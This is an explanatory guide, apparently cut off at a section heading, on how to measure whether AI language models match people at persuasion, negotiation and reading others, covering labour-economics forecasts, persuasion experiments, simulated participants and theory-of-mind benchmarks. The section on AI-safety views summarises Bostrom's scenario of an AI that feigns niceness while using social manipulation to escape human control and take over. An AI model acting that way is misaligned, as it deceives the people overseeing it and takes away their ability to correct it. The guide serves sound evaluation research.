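# How to assess whether AI systems lack human skill at persuasion, negotiation and advocacy

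## What social skill means and why machines were expected to lack it

Social skill is the ability to understand other people and to affect what they think and do. Diplomats, salespeople, campaigners and trial lawyers earn their living by it. Economists who studied automation in the 2010s tended to expect such work to be among the last that machines would take over, while some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) thought that skill at influencing people might be one of its more dangerous strengths. Researchers can now test these expectations by putting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in conversation with a person and measuring what happens.

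An experiment on social skill has to distinguish between terms that people blur in everyday speech. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. A neighbour who shows you two winters of heating bills to convince you to insulate your loft is persuading you, because you can check the bills and decide that your house is different. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their reasoning; *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of guilt-tripping someone into donating to charity. In a negotiation, parties who want different things try to agree on terms that either could refuse, as when a buyer and a seller haggle over a used car. Advocacy is arguing one side's case to a third party who decides. A parent who speaks up for a child at a school disciplinary meeting is an advocate,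 and has to win over the head teacher rather than the teacher who complained.

Scholars draw the line between persuasion and manipulation in different places. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. It contrasts this with "rational persuasion", which succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes awareness, in that a manipulator pursues a goal without the other person fully understanding what is happening. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also stresses that manipulation is often covert, and adds that emotional framing can sway a judgment without addressing the merits of the argument.

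None of these tests sorts every case. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* points out that charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without seeming to bypass anyone's reason. People also accept much of what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, which hardly makes ordinary testimony manipulative. This matters for measurement because surveys before and after a conversation can show that someone changed their mind, but not how it happened. Unless researchers also examine what the persuader wrote, a high score may reflect persuasion, manipulation or a mixture of the two.

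Jobs that depend on social skill also combine several abilities. A union's wage negotiator, for example, has to read people. She notices that the employer's finance director tenses up over pensions and relaxes over holidays. The core of this ability is what psychologists call theory of mind, working out what another person knows, wants, feels or intends. She also has to influence people, and gets the employer to accept a pension clause it had ruled out. She has to resist influence too, and holds firm when the other side announces at midnight that its offer will lapse in an hour. Finally, she needs the employer's trust, which she could not have earned in a single evening. When she warns that her members will strike, the employer believes her, because in ten years she has never bluffed.

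Even people can have some of these four abilities without the others. A swindler may be excellent at reading and influencing victims without ever needing to keep their trust, and a family doctor whom patients have relied on for decades may be very bad at haggling. There is even less reason to expect a machine to have all four together, so a good result on one is only weak evidence about the rest.

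### The economists' expectation

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) made the best-known forecast that work requiring social skill would resist automation. They estimated how susceptible 702 American occupations were to computerization, and argued that computers could already take over almost any task for which enough data existed, except where there was one of three engineering bottlenecks: perception and physical manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence, which they illustrated with negotiation, persuasion and care.

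Their method shows where the claim about machines entered. With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne read the job descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if they thought that state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. From O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor builds from surveys of workers and experts, they then took nine ratings of what each job demands. Four of these represented social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. A statistical classifier learned how the labels varied with the ratings. It gave each occupation a score *f*, which the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)), converted into a probability of computerisation, so a score of zero meant even odds. When they applied the classifier to all 702 occupations, it put 47 percent of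 US employment at high risk of computerisation.

Jobs at low risk of automation had an average persuasion rating of 48, against 32 for jobs at high risk. For negotiation, the averages were 44 and 30. Lawyers were classed as low risk, and paralegals and telemarketers as high risk. The reason given for telemarketers was that their work is interactive but doesn't need much social intelligence, though many people who have tried selling by telephone might disagree.

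Frey and Osborne's method measured how much social skill jobs call for and how consistently the researchers' labels followed those ratings. When they trained the classifier on half of the labelled jobs and tested it on the other half, across a hundred random splits, it scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. That is a good score, but it measures agreement with their own judgement. If the group was wrong about what machines could learn to do, the classifier would have reproduced the error across the other 632 occupations. They treated the labels as noisy guesses and accepted that nobody can know whether a job is computerisable until someone has computerised it.

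The evidence for the social bottleneck itself was thinner. Frey and Osborne noted that machines still had difficulty recognising human emotion in real time, and that responding to it sensibly was harder. They added that computers struggled even with text-only conversation, and cited the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges held typed conversations with a program and a person and tried to tell which was which. No program had yet fooled the judges convincingly. They attributed this to the mass of common sense that people share, which is hard to put into words and so hard to give to a program. They thought computers were unlikely to replace workers in socially demanding occupations over the next decade or two. A popular article of the time, The Conversation's *Machines on the march threaten almost half of modern jobs* (2013), advised workers to hone their creative and social skills,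 since it would be "quite a while" before machines caught up.

The economist David Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, rated the social demands of occupations by averaging four O\*NET items (coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness) and tracked the occupations through census data. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs with high social demands grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of the US labour force, while jobs that required much mathematics but little social contact shrank by 3.3 points. Real hourly wages rose by about 26 percent in jobs that demanded both kinds of skill and by about 6 percent in those that demanded mathematics alone.

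Deming also compared two generations of workers at ages 25 to 33. A person one standard deviation above average in social skill was 0.7 percentage points more likely to work full time in the older cohort and 3.0 points more likely in the younger one. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) later found that the growing return to social skill went largely to workers with a college education.

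The weak point in Deming's study is its measure of individual social skill. The surveys contained no proper test of it, so Deming used how outgoing people said they were and, in some analyses, whether they had joined clubs and sports teams at school. Outgoing people are not necessarily persuasive. In his economic model, social skill makes it easier to divide up work with colleagues, which is quite different from winning over a hostile juror. He took the claim that social interaction is hard to automate from earlier work by the economist David Autor, and qualified it with "at least so far". The argument was that people read and react to each other using tacit knowledge, which they cannot spell out, and that computers do badly at tasks whose rules programmers do not know.

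Two influential studies established that many jobs need social skill and that employers paid increasingly well for it. Neither compared people and machines on the same social task, and the O\*NET items they used don't cover resisting influence or trust that builds over years.

### The opposite expectation in AI safety

Meanwhile, writers concerned with the dangers of advanced AI had come to think that a machine might have too much social skill. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: social manipulation, hacking, strategy, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support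 and steer people towards the courses of action it prefers. In his takeover scenario, the AI pretends to be nice while it prepares.

Bostrom also allowed for very uneven skills. An AI that was strong in AI research might use that strength to build the social skills it lacked. He was describing what could happen and how much it would matter, without predicting that social manipulation would come before other skills. The same summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the whole line of thought on the grounds that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom compared a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

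On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, predicted in a post that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman did not specify a test or say which people AI would have to outperform.

Two years later Altman's worry had shifted. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he described a model that talks to the whole world and subtly convinces people of something without anyone, including the model, intending it. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade. But Cowen was arguably talking about something different, since his students resist one teacher in one course. Altman was imagining a slight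 influence on very many people at once, which a trial of single conversations might not detect.

The economists' argument and Altman's post lead to different predictions about a fair contest, in which an AI system and a group of experienced people get the same audience, topics and amount of time. If social intelligence is a bottleneck, the AI system should lose, and by a wider margin the more the task depends on reading and moving people. It might match a paralegal at searching case law and still fail to persuade an arbitrator. If Altman is right, the AI system should win at persuasion while it is still losing at much other skilled work. In text conversations with strangers, frontier models are now more persuasive than the expert humans tested, which is evidence against the bottleneck argument for that one task.

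But a single contest cannot settle the larger claims. Frey and Osborne labelled an occupation automatable only if a machine could do all of it, so a system that wrote better closing speeches than any barrister would not refute their forecast for lawyers. Bostrom's standard is higher still. A superpower in his sense must exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, and beating a few dozen debaters falls far short of that.

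### How a language model comes to hold a conversation

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers with no knowledge. Its developers feed it an enormous amount of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). Training then slightly adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. The text includes quarrels, love letters, sales pitches and interviews, and the network can better predict how these continue if it has picked up regularities in how people respond to one another. Developers then train the network to reply to people. They show it sample conversations, have people or other models grade its replies, and adjust it to make the better-graded kind more likely. When someone chats with the finished system, software passes it the conversation so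 far and it generates a reply one token at a time.

The argument from tacit knowledge assumed that a programmer would first have to know the rules of tact. Nobody writes down those rules when training a model, so the argument is much weaker, though this does not show that the model has acquired the skill.

Training of this kind rewards text that resembles what people write and that graders like, which is different from understanding a particular person. Suppose a user writes that her sister has stopped calling. A reply that calls this painful and asks whether the two have talked will read well, but it would fit thousands of such messages. If this user is relieved, the reply has misread her, and the mistake is hard to notice because the reply is fluent. To test whether a model reads people, a researcher needs a guess from it that could be wrong, such as what the user wants, and the user's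 own answer to compare it with. To test whether a model influences people, a researcher needs to compare what its audience believes or does afterwards with what similar people believe or do after a different conversation. Rating the elegance of its arguments does not measure this. The Loebner Prize had the same limitation, since it rewarded programs for seeming human, which they could do without changing anybody's mind.

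The social-skill gap is the amount by which an AI does worse than a named group of people on the same social task under stated conditions. The phrase has no definite meaning unless the assessor specifies the task, the people and the conditions. The same model could fall well short of experienced mediators at bringing a divorcing couple to agreement over several months of meetings, but do better than those mediators at changing a stranger's view of a tax policy in ten minutes of typing.

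## Choosing the task, the human comparison and the audience

It helps to choose the task first, then the conditions, the human comparison and the audience, because each choice limits the later ones. For example, the task determines whether trial lawyers are a suitable human comparison.

### Breaking a job into tasks

An experiment can test the tasks that lawyers do, but not "being a lawyer" as a whole. O\*NET, the database behind Frey and Osborne's forecast, also lists the tasks within each occupation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of office work in 44 occupations, started from this database. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 test tasks and matched each one to the O\*NET list, so readers can check which parts of an occupation the benchmark covers.

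GDPval doesn't cover persuasion or negotiation. It excludes tasks that involve communication between individuals, and it gives the model everything it needs in one prompt, to which no other party replies. A model could therefore do well on GDPval by writing an excellent settlement memo and still negotiate very badly on the phone call the memo was for.

Part of a lawyer's work in settling a claim is working out the other side's position, and an assessor can test this skill. For example, after a delivery van knocks a cyclist off her bicycle, her lawyer may try to get the van owner's insurer to pay without going to court. The assessor pauses the talks halfway and asks the lawyer to guess the largest sum the insurer's claims handler is allowed to pay, and which of the injuries the handler doubts. The handler wrote down both answers beforehand, so the assessor can measure how far off the lawyer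 is.

The lawyer also makes offers, and the score for these is the final settlement. The assessor compares it with the two parties' reservation prices, which are fixed in advance: the least the cyclist would accept and the most the insurer would pay.

Then the handler objects that the cyclist had no lights on. The assessor scores the lawyer's answer by asking the handler, before and after he hears it, how likely the insurer is to lose in court.

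Finally, the lawyer advises the cyclist on whether to accept the insurer's last offer of £30,000 or go to trial, which might bring £70,000 or nothing. Talking her into a trial because it is worth more on average would be bad advice if she can't afford to lose. A sensible score covers whether she can state the odds correctly and whether she still thinks a month later that she chose well.

Testing each task separately shows where a system is weak, but it misses how one task affects the next. A lawyer who misjudges the handler's limit will then make a poor offer, and a lawyer who has just insulted the handler will fail even with a good offer. The whole negotiation is therefore worth running as well. If a system does well on each task but badly in the full negotiation, it is probably failing to carry what it learns from one stage to the next.

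### Fixing the conditions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than several groups of human persuaders. The conversations were typed, took place between strangers, lasted a median of 14 minutes and mostly concerned British policy questions. Each of those conditions could affect the result.

The medium determines which abilities are tested. Typing removes voice and facial expression, and it rewards speed. In the experiment, championship debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words per reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. Assessors can choose whether to allow this difference. An AI system limited to human length and speed did no better than coached debaters.

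Stakes are harder to reproduce. A person who moves a slider from 40 to 55 on a survey loses nothing, whereas a claims handler who concedes £10,000 may have to explain it to his manager. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the stakes in one study by letting people donate some of a £1 bonus to charity, but the sum was small. In a negotiation test, the assessor can pay the person playing the handler a share of whatever he saves the insurer, so that each concession reduces his pay.

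A short test between strangers doesn't show how people persuade or negotiate once they know each other. A ten-minute limit favours whoever can say the most in that time, and it leaves no time for anyone to earn trust or be caught in a contradiction. Two lawyers in a small town who settle a dozen claims a year with each other learn to recognise each other's bluffs. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much real persuasion by text takes place within existing relationships, as when doctors message their patients, and that this can make messages unusually effective. Pairing the same people for several rounds can partly substitute for an existing relationship.

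### Choosing the people

A claim that an AI system is "as good as a human" may mean that it matches people who answer online surveys for £12 an hour. Randomly chosen crowd workers are untrained and have little reason to try hard. Matching them is relevant to concerns about fake comments on a website, but nearly useless for predicting what will happen to barristers. If the assessor first holds a contest among crowd workers and keeps the winners, parity means that the system matches people who are talented but untrained. Law students who have taken a negotiation course know the standard techniques but have little experience. Working professionals are the most relevant comparison for questions about jobs, provided that the test resembles their work.

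The choice of human comparison group makes a large difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead was 8.2 percentage points over random crowd workers but half that, 4.1 points, over championship debaters who had received coaching.

The comparison can't separate the effects of pay, preparation and practice from those of the debaters' much greater initial skill and their choice of topics. A cleaner test compares the results of the 43 debaters who took part both before and after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. Their effect rose by 1.0 point (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may have done nothing. But these debaters had already had paid research time and live practice, and the same eight hours might help a beginner much more.

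Professionals don't always make the strongest opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited fundraising canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. AI led them by 5.9 points on policy questions, slightly more than its lead over the best crowd workers. The canvassers had a week's notice of the topics but no paid preparation and no practice in the typed format, and arguing about policy isn't quite their job. AI also did better at raising money for a charity that the canvassers' firm had worked for, though those conversations were typed too.

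Evaluators in other fields have taken more care to give people a fair chance. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing machine-learning experiments, paid each of its 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Experts and AI systems had the same computing and time budgets, and the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. That restriction is worth copying in persuasion studies, because if crowd workers paste in a chatbot's answers, the study compares AI with AI. TasteVal also includes a deliberately poor submission for each task, which any serious attempt should beat.

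At least two experts attempted each task in TasteVal, and the best attempt counted. This is a demanding standard, but the best of ten attempts would be higher still, so the result depends partly on how many people tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks evaluators to justify any summary of human performance that is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. It also asks them to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, and how their test differed from the AI's. A report on social skill should give all of this, along with the participants' pay, preparation and practice.

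### Calculating the gap

To put a number on the social-skill gap, the assessor subtracts the mean AI score from the mean human score, using the same kind of audience for both:

gap = mean(human) − mean(AI)

A positive gap means that the AI system performs worse than the humans it is compared with. Against the coached debaters, the gap was −4.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −5.7 to −2.5), so the AI system performed better.

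If the scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(*s*ₕ²/*n*ₕ + *s*ₐ²/*n*ₐ), where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, *n* is their number, and the subscripts stand for human and AI. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap. Suppose human lawyers settle 100 claims for an average of £42,000 and an AI system settles 100 similar claims for an average of £40,000, with a standard deviation of £10,000 in both groups. The gap is £2,000 and its standard error is about £1,400, so the interval runs from roughly −£800 to £4,800. Because that range includes zero, the assessor still can't tell after 200 negotiations whether the lawyers or the AI system are better.

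Even that is optimistic if only five lawyers handled the 100 claims. A good lawyer will tend to do well on all twenty of her claims, so her results are not twenty independent pieces of evidence about lawyers. Any study that uses each participant more than once should allow for differences between individuals in its statistical model, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their persuaders.

A study can also fail to find a gap without showing parity. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI system down, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, but the interval around that estimate included leads of more than a point and a half for either side. An assessor who wants to claim parity should decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

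An average can hide types of case in which the AI system does worse than humans. Suppose the system gets £3,000 more than human lawyers on each of eight routine claims, and £7,000 less on each of two claims where the insurer alleges fraud. On average it is £1,000 ahead, yet a client accused of fraud should hire the human. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for such reversals and found none among their ten policy issues, on which AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. The lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants they examined. It was much smaller, at 3.7 points, among people who already leaned towards the persuader's side, perhaps because they had less room to move.

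People and AI systems can also get the same average result while behaving differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents built on GPT-4o could earn as much as people in a bargaining game. People mostly kept to exchanges they thought fair, while the models made concessions to get their proposals accepted. The models might do considerably worse against a counterpart who noticed this and held out for more, and their average earnings would not show this weakness.

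### Real people, simulated people and AI judges

The assessor still needs an audience for the lawyer's negotiation. It can be a real person, a simulated person (a language model playing the claims handler), or an AI judge (a language model that grades the finished conversation). Real people are slow and expensive. GDPval's experts took more than an hour on average just to compare two pieces of finished work. A simulated handler costs very little and is available at any time, but influencing a language model is a different achievement from influencing a person.

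Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with people. They took 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking, in which a language model normally plays the customer, and had 451 people play the customer instead. The same AI agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of cases with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Simulated customers tended to be wordy and polite, to give all their details at once, and to try another approach when the agent made a mistake, whereas a person might write "This is ridiculous". Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Prompting one model to behave more like the people in the study improved some of its habits but made it less like them overall.

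In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Agents did better with simulated customers than with people on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on the hardest ones. The simulated customers were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a study that relied on them would be least informative about those groups.

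Simulated people seem to do no better in persuasion than in customer service, which involves little of it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They assembled 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. They then asked eight models, each playing the poster, whether each reply changed its view. The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The best model scored 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

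Some of that error is unavoidable because individuals are hard to predict, but some of it was systematic. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new, whereas the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post and gave too little weight to emotional appeals. The models' judgments also matched each other considerably more than they matched people's. Much of the error is therefore shared, and averaging over several models will not remove it.

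Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, ran a cruder test with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim under discussion was true, or that it was false. Ordinary simulated persuadees changed their beliefs more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. When six persuaders were ranked by their effect on these simulated people, the naive one came first or second, ahead of several frontier models. It came last when the persuadee was the paper's own simulator, which keeps a running record of related beliefs and updates them in response to each argument. That simulator seems more realistic, but much of the evidence for this comes from another language model's ratings of how human it seemed. In a direct comparison with people's actual changes of belief, it was only slightly more accurate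 than the ordinary simulators.

In bargaining, simulated counterparts may accept behaviour that people wouldn't. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes a model buying a camera from another model. The buyer offers $480, then lowers its offer to $475 and then to $450, even though the seller has been coming down from $550 to $500. The buyer then returns to $480, and the seller accepts the price it rejected at the start. Oh and colleagues think such moves would probably stall with a human seller, who might reasonably feel mocked. They didn't test this with human sellers, and they saw the pattern mainly in small models such as GPT-4o mini. Even so, a high score against a simulated seller that tolerates these moves is weak evidence of skill with people.

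People and models also bargain differently when they face the same problem. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators opened near the middle of the range in which both sides would gain, and in 30 percent of cases they relied mainly on listening and sympathetic questions. The models tested relied mainly on these less than 5 percent of the time. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) found that models playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances, rarely offered reassurance or shared personal thoughts as human players do. A lawyer who practises only against these models would get little experience of being reassured or asked sympathetic questions.

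AI judges have a somewhat better record, but mostly on documents and other finished work, which are easier to judge than live interactions. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time when choosing the better of two pieces of work, and the experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a newer judge, which matched the experts on 23 of 32 such comparisons (72 percent), but with so few comparisons the true rate could be from about 55 to 84 percent. For live interactions, Zhou and colleagues found that an AI judge gave much higher ratings than customers did, both for how human-like the agent was and for how happy they would be to use it again.

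An AI judging persuasion can at best predict how an audience would respond, because it has no opinion of its own to change. The ChangeMyView results suggest that such predictions are poor.

Simulated people are still useful for rehearsing a study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) has models take part in a planned study and searches their reasoning for signs that they misunderstood a question or found a loophole. This often revealed problems that researchers otherwise found only in pilots with people, even where the simulated answers may not have been accurate. If a simulated claims handler misreads the instructions about his spending limit, a human one may well do the same, and it is cheaper to find this out before hiring fifty claims handlers.

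### Correcting many simulations with a few people

An assessor who can recruit only a small human sample takes a risk by simply pooling it with simulated participants. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe work by Cui and colleagues, who reran 156 published experiments with models in place of participants. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant with people. *Large Language Models* (2024) treats the problem as measurement error and concludes that simulated participants should amplify human ones and never fully replace them.

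Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for doing that. Say the assessor wants to know the average settlement that an AI lawyer obtains from human claims handlers, and can afford 50 handlers. Each of them negotiates with the AI lawyer, and so does a simulated "twin" with the same age, experience and caseload. The AI lawyer then negotiates with 2,000 more simulated handlers, whose backgrounds come from the same population. The estimate is

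estimate = human mean − λ × (mean of the 50 twins − mean of the other 2,000)

where λ (lambda) sets how much weight the simulations get.

Suppose that the human handlers pay £40,000 on average, their twins £46,000, and the other 2,000 simulated handlers £44,000. With λ = 1, the estimate is 40,000 − (46,000 − 44,000) = £38,000. The simulated handlers are too generous, by £6,000 in the cases where the assessor can check, but this error cancels because it raises both simulated averages. The remaining £2,000 difference between the twins and the other simulated handlers suggests that the 50 recruits happened to be more generous than usual, so the estimate comes down by that amount. With λ = 0.5 it would be £39,000, and with λ = 0 it would be the human average.

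The assessor chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. The gain in precision depends on *r*, the correlation across cases between the handlers' payments and their twins'. With *N* extra simulated handlers, *n* human handlers give about the same precision as *n* / (1 − *r*² / (1 + *n*/*N*)) human handlers alone. In this example, 50 people give the precision of about 66 if the correlation is 0.5, and of about 55 if it is 0.3.

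Gains in practice have been small. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which made the combined data as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. The method also assumes that the human and simulated backgrounds come from the same population, that the model did not train on the answers, and that the human sample is large enough to estimate the correction. A sample of fifty people is rather small for this, and with several hundred the assessor may not need the simulations.

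Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, recommend this kind of mixture for negotiation research. They suggest running thousands of negotiations between AI agents to compare, say, many degrees of warmth and dominance, and using smaller human samples to find out where people react differently. When the aim is to measure a gap between AI and human skill, this mainly makes the estimate of the AI mean more precise. An AI lawyer can negotiate with 2,000 simulated handlers overnight, but a human lawyer can't, so the human mean stays about as uncertain as before.

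### How a design can mislead

A weak human comparison group makes the AI system look better than it is, and a careless set-up makes it look worse. A common mistake is to confuse refusal with inability. A model that has to play a tough insurer may refuse to bluff because its developer trained it to be honest. If the assessor records that refusal as a failed negotiation worth £0, the average mixes what the model can do with what it is willing to do. Assessors should count refusals separately and report the score both with and without them. Refusal and inability aren't always easy to distinguish. In *LLM Rationalis?*, several models playing the seller revealed the lowest price they would take, against instructions, which might be poor bargaining or a habit of candour.

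A model may also do badly because its prompt is poor. When Oh and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider the seller's likely costs and flexibility before each move, its score as a buyer rose from 1.12 to 1.64 on a scale with a maximum of 3. Human negotiators get briefings, so a fair comparison gives the model one too.

A finding that AI falls short of people can also go out of date within months, whereas later models won't undo a finding that an AI system beat a group of people. Hackenburg and colleagues recall that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and could not match professional debaters. The models that asked so few sympathetic questions in *LLM Rationalis?* were small ones from the GPT-4 generation, and may be weak evidence about current systems. Any report of a weakness should therefore always give the model's name and the date of the test.

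Finally, the test may be in the model's training data. Business schools have used some negotiation exercises for decades, and the data may include teaching notes that reveal the other side's secret limit. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios. An assessor can write new cases and keep them off the internet, or define a large set of possible cases by varying the injury, the insurer's limit and the strength of the evidence, and draw from it at random. Changing only the names, or turning a cyclist into a motorcyclist, is not enough, because a model trained on the original can still match the new version to it.

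## Testing whether a model can read people

Tests of how well a model reads people range from three-sentence stories to live conversations and videos of strangers. Short written tests cost little to run and have clear answers, but they leave out most of what makes a claims handler or a juror hard to read.

### Stories and questionnaires

The simplest test is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne then moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know Anne moved the marble. Children develop the ability to understand false beliefs at around four to six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

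By 2024, GPT-4 matched people on stories about false beliefs and did better than people on irony and other non-literal speech. But small changes to a story often produced wrong answers. In one well-known item, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, she will expect chocolate. If it is transparent, she can see the popcorn, yet early models often still answered "chocolate". A model that has only processed text may make this mistake because it has a poor grasp of transparent bags rather than of beliefs.

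These results are now mostly outdated, and researchers have turned to tests in which the model takes part in an interaction. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a repeated game between an employee, who chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer, who chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player, so the player earned more by anticipating its choices. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 human participants, while GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model earned less. GPT-5 also outplayed the human participants in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

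The contest favored the models, which received the history of the game in writing, while people had three or four seconds per move. Higher earnings also did not always come from reading the other player better. When the researchers told Gemini to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although more than half of its predictions were wrong.

In emotional-intelligence and situational-judgment questionnaires, the test-taker identifies a feeling or a sensible response. A typical item might describe a colleague who has just missed a promotion and says "I'm fine, honestly", then offer four possible replies. EmoBench, from 2024, has 400 multiple-choice questions on emotions and how to respond to them. In EQ-Bench3, from 2025, the model acts out a scene and an AI judge grades the performance.

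Other questionnaires ask people to rate their own social skill, but these ratings are a poor guide to how well they read others. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave one to about 280 people who also judged whether pairs of speakers knew each other. Self-rated skill had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their judgments from audio (0.03) or video (−0.12). A model's answers to the same questions would presumably be an even poorer guide to its skill.

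### Predicting a real person's reply

In *PERSO*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) built a test from 200 threads on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Chen and colleagues used. Each thread contains a poster's opinion, one reply that changed the poster's mind and one that did not. The benchmark separates two skills.

In the behavioural task, the model sees the opinion and both replies, and rates how persuasive each reply is. The reply it rates higher counts as its choice of the one that worked. In the cognitive task, the model sees the opinion and only one reply, and predicts what the poster will believe, feel and intend when answering it. In one thread, a persuader argued from medical progress, and the poster conceded that medicine needed to advance further but kept a broader worry about well-being. Without seeing this answer, the model must pick the correct description of it from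 four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct option from the poster's answer, then three wrong ones.

The human participants were three computer science students, who each judged 20 pairs of replies and 40 questions of each cognitive type. The scores below are percentages correct.

| | Choosing the reply that worked | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (without extended reasoning) | 76.0 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 75.0 |
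| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 |
| Average of the three students | 60.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 72.5 |
| Best student on each task | 75.0 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 85.0 |
| Surface cues | 65.5 | 21.0 | 23.3 | 11.8 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The surface cue for choosing a reply is its length. Always picking the longer reply beats the average student, and classifiers that also used features such as sentiment and readability did about the same, at 62.5 to 68 percent. For the cognitive questions, the surface cue is how similar each option is to the text, and it does not help.

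To check the effect of length, Zamani and colleagues removed 33 pairs in which the winning reply was at least about five times longer than the other. On the remaining pairs, always picking the longer reply would be right about 59 percent of the time. Qwen scored 71 percent, so it was using something besides length, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 58 percent and may not have been.

The comparison with people is much weaker. The best student got 15 out of 20 right (75 percent), which is compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 90 percent. Picking the best of three people after seeing their scores also biases the human result upward. The data show that good models are well above chance at both tasks, but not whether they are better or worse than skilled people.

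The models also did much better on PERSO than those in Chen and colleagues' study, where models judged each reply on its own and did barely better than chance. PERSO is probably easier because the model compares two replies side by side, and the successful one always has more upvotes.

A model that is better than others at inferring a person's state of mind can be worse at choosing a reply. Of three DeepSeek models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best at inferring belief, emotion and intent but the worst at choosing the reply that worked.

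### Choosing what to say next

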